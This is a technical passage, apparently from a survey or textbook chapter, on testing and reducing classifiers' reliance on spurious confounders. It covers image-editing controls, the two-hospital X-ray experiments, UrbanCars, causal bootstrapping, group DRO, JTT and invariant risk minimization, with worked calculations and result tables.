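Removal is a less clean test than it sounds. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that pixels can't simply be removed from an image. Something has to fill the space, and the filler also affects the model's output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a photograph with random blocks masked out, which a classifier labels "crossword puzzle".

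*Salient ImageNet* (2021) adds random noise to the region containing the confounder instead of covering it with a black patch. Standard ImageNet models did not train on images with black regions, so a fall in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar patch or from the loss of the confounder. Noise also keeps some of the original content. However, *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2023) compares its method with one that replaces the background of skin photographs with noise, and suggests that the noise itself causes a shift that hurts the model.

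A better approach is to measure the effect of the edit separately. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one test set the new background came from the same class as the object, and in another it came from a random class. Both contain the same kind of cutting and pasting, so the difference between them isolates the information in the background. These are the results for two ResNet-50 networks:

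| | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Fall from original to random | 19.9 points | 20.7 points |
| Fall from same class to random | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The same-class set shows that the second network relies on backgrounds more than twice as much as the first, and that most of the first network's loss of accuracy comes from the editing. Without this set, the two networks would seem to rely on backgrounds about equally.

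Anyone who edits test images can include a control like this by making the same edit without changing the confounder's value. If the training images are composites, the builder can also reuse the procedure that made them, so that the edited images look no stranger than the training images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this for Waterbirds and for UrbanCars, a dataset of pasted cars described below. They discard any pair of images in which the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious traces.

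Another way to avoid editing is to collect photographs that show the confounder without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) does this with, for example, pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds. If a classifier still predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone is enough to trigger that prediction. These photographs do not show whether the classifier would recognize a hummingbird without a feeder, so they can only supplement the designs in the table.

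### Accuracy depends on the mix

Call a test example "agreeing" if its confounder has the value that went with its label in training, and "conflicting" if not. Suppose a test set has N examples and a share s of them agree. If the model is right on a share a of the agreeing examples and a share b of the conflicting ones, it answers sN·a + (1 − s)N·b examples correctly. Dividing by N gives

accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·b

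For a model with a = 0.97 and b = 0.30, the same predictions produce very different scores:

| Share agreeing (s) | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, as in training | 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.30 | 94% |
| 0.50, unconfounded | 0.50 × 0.97 + 0.50 × 0.30 | 64% |
| 0.05, reversed | 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.30 | 33% |

The formula is a straight line in s with slope a − b, so a reader who knows the accuracy at two values of s can recover a and b. Here, the unrounded scores of 93.65% and 33.35% give a slope of 0.603/0.90 = 0.67.

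It can also help show what a test set contains. With k equally common classes, each with its own confounder value, random assignment makes 1/k of the examples agree, which is half for two classes and a tenth for ten. Darlow and colleagues matched ten background colours perfectly to ten digits in training, and their untreated network scored 0.00% on a test set with colours "sampled independently at random". A network that follows colour completely has a = 1 and b = 0, so it should score about 10% on such a set. The zero suggests that the test set had no agreeing images, which would make it a reversed set. On the original white-on-black digits, the same network scored 10.6%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer.

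The formula assumes that a and b stay the same when s changes. This holds if the builder changes only the mix and draws each group from the same pool of images. But a and b are averages over classes, and a model may classify conflicting waterbirds much less accurately than conflicting landbirds. If the balance of classes changes along with s, the formula needs a separate term for each group.

The mix also determines how precisely a test set measures b. Among 1,000 test images with s = 0.95, only 50 conflict. If b is 0.30, its standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50), or about 6.5 points. In a balanced set of the same size, 500 images conflict and the standard error is about 2 points. The test set need not match the training data's proportions, so it is usually best to make the groups equal in size and compute the score for any other mix from the formula.

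### Two hospitals and four test sets

*Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment similar to the pneumonia example, except that the researchers controlled the correlation. They combined chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Stanford Hospital in California. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They sampled the images so that 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% of the patients with atelectasis came from Boston, and the same share of the patients without it came from Stanford.

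They tested each model on four sets, none of which they used for training or validation. The confounded set kept the training link between hospital and disease, the unconfounded set had no such link, and the reversed set had the opposite link. The unseen set contained unconfounded images from a third source, the NIH.

These are the AUCs with a training share of 95% and the hospital recorded for every image:

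| Model | Unconfounded | Reversed | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
| Untreated, with the hospital as an extra input | 0.593 | 0.075 | not applicable |
| Oversampled to balance the hospitals | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
| Causally resampled | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |

The last model was trained on data resampled by causal bootstrapping, which used weights from a causal graph so that the hospital no longer predicted the disease.

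An AUC of 0.091 is much worse than guessing, because the model ranks the healthy patient above the sick one in 91% of pairs. A model that had learned nothing would score about 0.5 on every test set. To score so far below 0.5, the model must have learned a pattern that is reversed in this test set.

The AUC of 0.581 does not show that the model learned almost nothing about atelectasis. An AUC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the accuracy formula does not apply, but a similar calculation does. In the unconfounded set, half of these pairs come from the same hospital. Guessing from the hospital identifies the sick patient correctly in a quarter of the pairs and incorrectly in another quarter. If the reversed set mirrors the 95% share, guessing from the hospital is wrong in about 90% of its pairs, and 9.5% of pairs come from the same hospital.

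If the model ranks nearly all pairs correctly when the hospital helps, the two published scores imply that it ranks about 65% of same-hospital pairs correctly and only about 3% of those in which the hospital misleads. The untreated model's score of 0.643 on the NIH images supports this estimate, because those images all come from one source and the difference between Boston and Stanford cannot help or mislead the model. This model had learned to detect the disease to some extent, though less well than the resampled model, which scored 0.740.

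The resampled model's scores on the three test sets differ by little more than 0.01, as expected of a model that ignores the hospital. A model that guesses would also have similar scores across the test sets, so the scores need to be close to those of a model trained on unconfounded data as well. If the first three scores had been similar and only the last had dropped, the likely cause would have been some other difference at the new hospital, such as its equipment or patients.

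Simple oversampling did at least as well as causal resampling here. Gowda and colleagues justify the causal method by pointing to situations where nobody recorded the hospital, which makes oversampling by hospital impossible.

The untreated models' losses were small at low correlations and grew as the correlation rose. They also depended on the task. Gowda and colleagues compared several datasets at 95% correlation and found a smaller gap between the unconfounded and reversed scores when the intended feature was easier to learn. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this pattern is a reason not to compare gap sizes across benchmarks.

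### Sweeping the test correlation

Relying on a single test set can lead a builder to choose the wrong model. The model above, with a = 0.97 and b = 0.30, scores 9 points higher than a steadier one with a = 0.85 and b = 0.80 when 95% of the test examples agree, but 19 points lower when half of them do. Their scores are equal at s = 0.81, so the better choice depends on what share of examples will agree in use, which the builder usually doesn't know.

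Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, tested each model on nine simulated sets of 1,000 examples. The share of examples whose label and confounder agreed, s, fell from 90% in the first set to 10% in the last, in steps of ten points. With balanced classes and a balanced confounder, the correlation between label and confounder is 2s − 1, so it ran from +0.8 through zero to −0.8. The first test set matched the training data. They repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

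The sweep exposed a weakness in methods that adjust only the training data. Models trained on adjusted or matched data still did better on some of the nine sets than on others. The reason is clearest in the linear case. Suppose a measurement X depends on the outcome Y and the confounder C,

X = β_Y·Y + β_C·C + noise

and the model predicts Y as wX. Even if training gave w a value free of confounding, the test measurement still contains C. From Chaibub Neto and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error, one can work out that each unit of covariance between Y and C in the test data changes the error by

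2wβ_C(wβ_Y − 1)

This is zero only in special cases, such as β_C = 0. Subtracting β_C·C from the test measurements as well removes the dependence, and the model tested with this correction had a flat curve. The correction requires the confounder's value for every test case, but not the label. A sloping curve therefore shows that the confounder affects the predictions, but not that the model learned the spurious correlation in training.

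A sweep should change one thing at a time. In a second version of the simulation, the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 10% as the correlation changed, so either change could explain a fall in the score. Gowda and colleagues vary the correlation in training, but their confounded and reversed test sets change with it. When the score on the reversed set falls as the training correlation rises, the model may be relying more on the hospital, but the test set also contains more conflicting patients. Chaibub Neto and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by fixing the trained model and varying only the test set.

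Nine test sets are more than needed to measure accuracy. If they all draw on the same groups, accuracy plotted against s is a straight line between b and a, and one balanced set with group labels determines it. Extra points mainly check that the assumptions hold. A sweep shows more for AUC, which follows a curve in s because it depends on pairs of examples. For either metric, the builder can usually save the model's predictions on one large balanced set and reweight them, unless the method adapts to each batch of test data.

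With real data, the builder may have too few conflicting cases to test a full range of correlations. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also worked with smartphone movement recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease, where age was the confounder. They set aside 900 records in which the link between age and disease was reversed, then split the rest into 2,933 training records and 901 test records with the original link. The unadjusted model did best on the ordinary test set, but its performance dropped the most on the reversed one. The model that adjusted both training and test features had the smallest drop. Setting conflicting records aside for testing leaves fewer for training, which strengthens the spurious correlation in the training data.

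### Several confounders at once: UrbanCars

All of these designs vary one confounder. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two, the background and a second object. Each image shows a car in the centre with the object to its right, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background may be an alley or a forest road, for example, and the object may be a fire hydrant or a cow.

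In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. According to *GRIT* (2025), the training set has 8,000 images, so each type of car has only 10 images in which neither matches. The test set has 125 images in each of the eight groups.

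Li and colleagues first compute the accuracy with the groups weighted as in training. They then report how far accuracy falls below that figure when the background misleads, when the object misleads and when both do:

| Training method | Accuracy, weighted as in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
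| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO is a debiasing method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Training with only the background labels shrank the background gap but more than doubled the object gap. With only the object labels, the reverse happened. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Either result would have looked like a success on a benchmark with only one confounder.

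*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation based on a linear model, in which each cue raises the score if it points to the right class and lowers it if it points to the wrong one. Suppose the car contributes 3, the background 2 and the object 4. When only the object misleads, the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. If a debiasing method removes the background's influence, the score falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the model is wrong, although the weight on the object has not changed. The model has lost a cue that happened to point to the right class. When the background and object both mislead, the same change improves the score from −3 to −1. So a wider object gap does not prove that the model relies more on the object than before.

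Alavi trained models on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second confounder, using images with the background replaced, the watermark altered, or both. Replacing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Altering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background replaced, 85.8% with the watermark altered, and 98.2% with both edits. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group because worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown the losses.

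The gaps can also be misleading without the accuracies behind them, because a method with a smaller gap can still be less accurate. One method in Li and colleagues' comparison trims every group to the size of the smallest. When it is given labels for both cues, its gap on images where both cues are misleading is only 6.3 points, against 16.4 for group DRO. But its weighted accuracy is 71.1%, so it gets 64.8% of those images right, while group DRO gets 75.2%.

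The Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, has small gaps and high accuracy, but it trains on images with backgrounds and objects swapped between classes. Such swaps are easy to make in a dataset built by pasting images together. Alavi reports that a related method reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars with the benchmark's own swaps, but 72.0% with edits made by an image generator.

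Benchmark builders can make versions with one confounder at a time to find out whether a problem comes from a single confounder or from having two. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses three versions of UrbanCars, in which the label is correlated with only the background, only the object, or both.

Adding more confounders quickly shrinks the rarest training groups. If three independent confounders each match the class in 95% of training images, all three mislead in only one image in 8,000. A test set with two classes then needs 16 groups, or 2,000 images at 125 per group. The benchmark still covers only confounders that someone thought to include. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) makes this criticism of UrbanCars and similar datasets, which have few spurious correlations, narrow tasks and group labels known in advance.

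## Methods that act before or during training

When every training example has a group label, the most direct remedy is to change how much each group counts. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Resampling draws examples with probabilities proportional to the same weights, so some appear several times and others not at all. The weight is often one divided by the size of the example's group, which gives every group the same total weight.

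### Deriving the weights from a causal graph

Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, start from the causal graph instead. Theirs is the resampling method that Gowda and colleagues later ran on X-rays from two hospitals. Write x for the image, y for the label and u for the hospital, and suppose the hospital influences both the label and the image. In the training data, images with label y follow

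P(x | y) = Σ_u P(x | y, u) · P(u | y)

The trouble lies in P(u | y), because the mix of hospitals differs between sick and healthy patients. If an experimenter could set the label without regard to the hospital, both classes would have the same mix, and the images would follow

P(x | do(y)) = Σ_u P(x | y, u) · P(u)

where do(y) stands for setting the label from outside. Multiplying and dividing by P(y | u) turns each term of this sum into P(x, y, u) / P(y | u). The dataset itself is an estimate of P(x, y, u) that puts a probability of 1/N on each of its N examples. So to produce images for label y, one draws from the examples with that label and gives each the weight

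1 / (N · P(y | u))

Here are the weights for an invented set of 1,000 images:

| Group | Images | P(label given hospital) | Weight per image | Total weight | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital A | 480 | 0.8 | 0.00125 | 0.6 | 312 |
| Pneumonia, hospital B | 40 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 208 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 120 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 288 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 360 | 0.9 | 0.00111 | 0.4 | 192 |

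Hospital A supplied 92% of the pneumonia images and 25% of the healthy ones. After resampling, it supplies 60% of each, which is its share of the whole dataset. The last column keeps the original class sizes of 520 and 480, although the builder could choose others. Giving all four groups equal weight would also break the link between hospital and diagnosis, but it would change each hospital's share to 50%.

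The method adds no new information about the rare group. The 208 draws for pneumonia at hospital B come from 40 images, so each appears about five times, and the copies don't reduce the geometric skew. Because the weights are uneven, an average over the 520 pneumonia images is about as precise as one over 211 equally weighted images. If the data are fully confounded, P(y | u) is zero for some group, and that group has no images to draw. Estimates of P(y | u) also become unreliable when u consists of many variables.

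Little and Badawy tested the method on handwritten 2s and 6s whose brightness depended on the digit. A random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, scored 96% on confounded test data and 58% on unconfounded data, where guessing would score 50%. After resampling, it scored 97% on the confounded data and 93% on the unconfounded data. The gain was smaller on voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, which came from three experiments in different laboratories. The score on unconfounded data rose from 57% to 69%, while the score on confounded data fell from 90% to 73%.

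A fair test of either kind of weighting needs the confounder's value for every training example and some examples in every group. The builder should set the test images aside before resampling, or copies of the same image will end up in both the training and test sets. The comparison should also include plain group balancing, which did at least as well as the causal weights on the two-hospital X-rays.

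### What a mediator adds

Group weights are no use if nobody recorded the hospital. Causal bootstrapping can still work if the data include a **mediator**, a measured variable z through which the label affects the image. Gowda and colleagues give the example of a disease biomarker. Two conditions matter most: the disease must affect the image only through the biomarker, and the hidden confounder must affect the biomarker only through the disease. The distribution to sample from is then

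P(x | do(y)) = Σ_z P(z | y) · Σ_y′ P(x | y′, z) · P(y′)

where y′ runs over all the labels. By the same steps as before, an example with its own label y_n and mediator value z_n gets the weight

P(z_n | y) / (N · P(z_n | y_n))

when drawing for class y. Unlike before, images from either class can be drawn, and each takes the label of the class it was drawn for. Suppose the biomarker is positive in 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. A healthy patient with a positive biomarker has a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, divided by N, in the draw for the pneumonia class. A sick patient with a positive biomarker has a weight of 1/N.

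Relabelling a healthy patient's image as pneumonia removes the confounding, even though it looks like a mistake. On average, each patient contributes a weight of 1/N to each class, whatever their diagnosis. Both classes therefore have the same mix of hospitals, although the calculation doesn't use the hospital. However, if the image shows signs of disease that the biomarker misses, the relabelled images really are wrong.

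In their X-ray experiment with a correlation of 95%, Gowda and colleagues hid the hospital and supplied a mediator with these same percentages. The resampled model had an AUC of 0.736 on the unconfounded test set and 0.739 on the reversed one, compared with 0.590 and 0.171 for an untreated model. Feeding the mediator to the network as an extra input gave AUCs of 0.893 and 0.665. That network was more accurate on the unconfounded set but still relied on the hospital. It also needs the mediator for every new patient, whereas the resampled model needs it only in training.

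The researchers generated the mediator, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. A benchmark with a real mediator would be a harder test. When one confounder is recorded and another is not, balancing only the recorded one leaves the other in place. In Gowda and colleagues' synthetic data, the performance of a model balanced this way fell by more than 24% on the unconfounded and reversed test sets. *Mechanism Learning* (2024) uses the mediator weights for several unknown confounders at once, and recommends considering equal class sizes in the resampled data when the classes are unbalanced.

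### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Fixed weights depend only on the size of each group, not on how hard it is to learn. **Group distributionally robust optimization** (group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is

minimize over models: the largest of the groups' average losses

Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights sum to one. At each step the algorithm multiplies each q_g by exp(η · loss_g), where η is a small step size, rescales the weights so they sum to one again, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2.0. With η = 0.5, which is much larger than usual but makes the effect visible, the fourth group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.46 in one step.

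The method needs group labels for all the training data. It also fails when a network fits every training example, because all the losses are then close to zero, including those of groups on which the network will do badly at test time. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to combine it with strong regularization, which penalizes large weights in the network, or stop training early. If a group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, so the method keeps giving that group more weight in training at the expense of groups that could improve.

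Group DRO's results also depend on whether the benchmark supplies groups or only environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under standard conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the losses. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, and therefore under any weighting of them, so minimizing the worse environment's loss does not help. If groups are defined by label and colour, weighting them can make colour uninformative. A comparison is therefore unfair if group DRO is given only environments and another method is given groups.

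Defining groups by the wrong attribute can also do harm. On UrbanCars, training with labels for one confounder widened the accuracy gap for the other.

### Just Train Twice

**Just Train Twice** (JTT) does not need group labels for the training data. It trains a standard model briefly, collects the training examples this model gets wrong, and trains a second model from scratch with extra weight on those examples. The idea is that a model that has learned mainly the shortcut will make its mistakes on the minority groups.

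In the ideal case on Waterbirds, the first model would use only the background, so it would misclassify only the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Giving these 240 images 19 times the usual weight would almost exactly balance the backgrounds within each class, since there are 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

In practice, a first model that trains for too long also fits the minority images, leaving no errors to collect. The errors can also include mislabelled images. If 5% of the images break the correlation and a random 5% of the labels are wrong, half the errors of a background-only model will be correctly labelled minority images and half will be mislabelled majority images. The second model then puts extra weight on both. If the data are fully confounded, there are no minority images to find.

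JTT usually needs group labels in the validation data to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to add, so calling it free of group labels is misleading. It also needs the first model to make enough errors. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) leaves JTT out of its tests on toxic comments because the standard model's error rate of about 3% was too low for the second stage to converge. In the same paper, JTT lowered the accuracy of the language model BERT on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, from 80.1% to 75.4%. A benchmark should therefore report the size of JTT's error set and the share of it that comes from each minority group. Otherwise, a poor score could mean either that the first model found the wrong examples or that adding weight to the right ones did not help.

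### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses differences between environments instead of group labels. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing R_e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: for every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss in e than w

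In Colored MNIST, suppose Φ keeps only the colour. The best classifier for one environment assigns 80% probability to the label the colour indicates, and the best for the other assigns 90%, so no single classifier is best in both and Φ violates the constraint. If Φ keeps only the digit, the best classifier in both environments assigns 75% probability to the label the digit indicates, so Φ satisfies the constraint.

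This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem in each environment for every Φ under consideration. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids this by merging the classifier into Φ, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. It multiplies that output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and asks whether changing w slightly would reduce the loss:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

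If the slope is not zero, the predictions are too confident or not confident enough in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the slope penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

A small calculation shows how strong the IRMv1 penalty must be to favour a digit model over a colour model. Label, colour and digit each take the value +1 or −1, and the loss is ½(prediction − label)². For a model that predicts 0.7 times the colour, the slope is 0.7 × (0.7 − r), where r is the average of colour times label. Since r is 0.6 in the 80% environment and 0.8 in the 90% environment, the slopes are +0.07 and −0.07, and their squares add up to 0.0098. A model that predicts 0.5 times the digit has a slope of zero in both environments, but its losses add up to 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the colour model. When λ times the squared slopes is added to the losses, the digit model has the lower total only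 if λ is above about 25.

These are the accuracies that *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports for small neural networks:

| Model | Training environments | Reversed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training, grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM recovers most of the colour-blind model's accuracy without colour being specified as the confounder. Its accuracy falls by about four points between training and test, so its predictions probably still depend slightly on colour.

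Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this comparison favored IRM, because its settings were chosen using results that included the test environment, while the settings for standard training were arbitrary. They reran both methods with randomly chosen settings and the squared loss. IRM still generally had a clearly lower test loss, but choosing a model by its results on the training environments would have picked one that did worse at test than always predicting zero.

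A benchmark can test IRM only if it has at least two labelled environments in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs but the link between the intended feature and the label stays the same. The one-to-one form of Spawrious meets this requirement. Waterbirds has a single training set, and splitting it at random gives two environments with the same correlation, so IRM learns nothing extra from the split.

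### Why the practical version can fail

Kamath and colleagues found a failure in an almost identical task. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, digit and colour, and made the digit right 90% of the time in both environments and colour right 80% and 75% of the time. The digit is now the stronger signal, so the task should be easier. These are the squared losses when colour is right only 10% of the time at test:

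| Predictor | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Ideal IRM, using the digit only | 0.18 |
| Standard training | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than standard training does because its penalty checks only the overall scale of the predictions. When digit and colour agree, the learned predictor outputs 0.956, which is slightly too confident in both environments. When they disagree, it outputs 0.294 in favour of the digit, which is not confident enough in either. The two errors cancel exactly in the slope used to calculate the penalty, so the penalty is zero. They also cancel in any other environment where the digit is right 90% of the time, and adding training environments in which colour is right more than 72% of the time leads to the same predictor.

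The first three predictors' final classifications all follow the digit, so their accuracy is the same and the failure appears only in the loss. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss it. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured images with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as standard training. The failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-input task.

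Even the ideal version can fail on small samples. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and changed the rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, as random sampling might. The only predictor that still satisfied the exact constraint was the one that always predicts zero. A moderate λ tolerates such differences, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

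### How many environments are enough

In the ideal version of this task, two environments are enough to single out the digit, but the task has only one confounder with two values. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a more general model. Each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. All the features are normally distributed around their averages, and the learner has unlimited data.

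If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, its solution uses environmental features. A predictor that uses only environmental features can even meet the constraint and have a lower training loss than the invariant one. A photograph may have hundreds of changeable properties, and benchmarks rarely have more than a few environments, so the theory gives little reason to expect IRM to work on images.

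More environments may not help if the mixture is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the invariant one near the training environments and like standard training elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny because it depends only on the training data, yet its accuracy is close to zero when the environmental correlations are reversed. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training a network will find it. Still, a low value of the IRM objective is no evidence that a model will pass a test with reversed correlations.

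*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a guarantee for the linear case, but the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the input. The paper calls this result pessimistic because two environments were often sufficient in its experiments. It gives no guarantee for the non-linear case.

### Testing IRM on language

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, applied IRM to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They started with a toy problem and moved in stages to real text.

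In the toy version, each sentence was a single letter, and an extra letter served as the confounder. The extra letter agreed with the label in 80% of the examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none of the test examples. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Standard training scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% on the test data, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100%.

Next they took real sentence pairs from SNLI and put one of three marker tokens in front of the second sentence. The marker matched the label in 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other. They fine-tuned BERT with each method, and with standard training on the original data as a reference:

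| Share of test markers that match | No markers in training | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| 33%, unconfounded | 89.3% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| 0% | 88.9% | 79.2% | 83.5% |

IRM recovered about half of the accuracy that standard training lost on the unconfounded set, and slightly less than half when no marker matched. There was less to gain than in the toy problem because BERT, trained without markers, predicts the label correctly about 90% of the time, while the marker predicts it only 80% of the time. Standard training therefore gained nothing by relying on the marker alone. Colored MNIST and the toy problem both use label noise to make the spurious feature more predictive than the real ones, which makes standard training look worse and IRM look better than they would on most real tasks.

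The last stage used biases already present in the data, such as the tendency for sentence pairs that share many words to be labelled "follows". Because the strength of such a bias can't be set directly, Dranker and colleagues trained a model that saw only the biased feature. They used its predictions to sort examples into those that fit the bias, those that contradict it and those without it, then mixed these groups into environments with the desired bias strength. IRM again outperformed standard training, but only slightly, and results varied widely between random seeds. IRM tended to do better when the bias was strong and present in most examples and the training set was large, while standard training did better if any of these conditions was missing. Dranker and colleagues note that on images, carefully tuned standard training had already outperformed all the alternatives in the DomainBed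 test suite.

A benchmark for IRM should therefore vary the strength of the bias, the share of examples that have it, and the amount of data, and report the results for every random seed.

### Selecting a tenth of the data

Some newer methods return to standard training and change only the data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) keep 10% of the training examples, chosen without group labels by how a model learns them.

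1. Train a first model that exaggerates the shortcut. After each pass through the data, give each example the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so that examples the model already finds easy count more in the next pass.
2. Freeze this model and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's predicted probabilities to the second model's outputs. The second model then gains little by learning the shortcut again.
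3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for each model. A high average in the first model suggests that the shortcut does not work for that example. The average in the second measures how hard the intended feature is.
4. Cluster the examples by their losses in the first model, and select at random from the high-loss cluster until it is used up or the quota is full. Fill any remaining places from the other cluster, using the second model's scores.
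5. Train a new model on the selection in the standard way.

A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images. If the clustering worked perfectly, all 240 minority images would be in the selection and would make up half of it.

The table gives worst-group accuracies. The coloured digits are a version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the training images follow the correlation. MetaShift contains natural photographs sorted by context, and UrbanCars-B is a variant of UrbanCars. Fazla and Hashemi took the starred scores from earlier papers, so these are better treated as past results than as part of a controlled comparison.

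| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, balanced classes | None | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Standard training, balanced groups | Training, validation | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | Training, validation | 91.4%* | 58.7%* | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.0%* | 74.0%* | – | – |
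| Standard training on the selected tenth | None | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The selected tenth does best in every column, but on Waterbirds its lead over group DRO is well within the variation between runs. It does better than balanced groups on the worst group there, but its average accuracy is lower, at 92.8% compared with 98.2%. Group balancing is close to group DRO or ahead of it throughout. Balancing the classes alone gives 81.2% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard training. The training set-ups differ, but a new method should have to beat 81.2%.

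Fazla and Hashemi also tried other ways of choosing a tenth of the examples. Random selection gave 62.2% on Waterbirds, and random selection with balanced groups, which needs the labels, gave 92.7%. Keeping the examples with the largest errors early in training gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, so that rule would have looked nearly as good if they had tested only on Waterbirds.

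The method assumes that a model learns the shortcut first. In Fazla and Hashemi's theory this happens when

(strength of the shortcut) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the intended feature)

where α is the share of training examples that follow the correlation. At α = 0.95 the shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the intended feature. At α = 0.6 it must be five times as strong. If the intended feature is the easier one, the first model will learn that instead, and the selection will favour examples for which the right answer is hard to see. The saving in data is also smaller than it sounds, because both scoring models train on the full dataset. A benchmark for such methods should include a task in which the confounder is harder to learn than the intended feature, and should count the cost of scoring.

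### Finding shortcuts in text and turning them into groups

When a dataset has no group labels, a program can also generate them. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, a language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false, such as a test for a negation word in the second sentence. The system keeps a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

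The system also tests whether a classifier uses the pattern, since an association in the data does not show this. One language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second checks the edits. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct answer. The pattern counts as a shortcut only if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label. The code for each confirmed pattern then divides the training data into groups by pattern and label, and any method that needs groups can use them.

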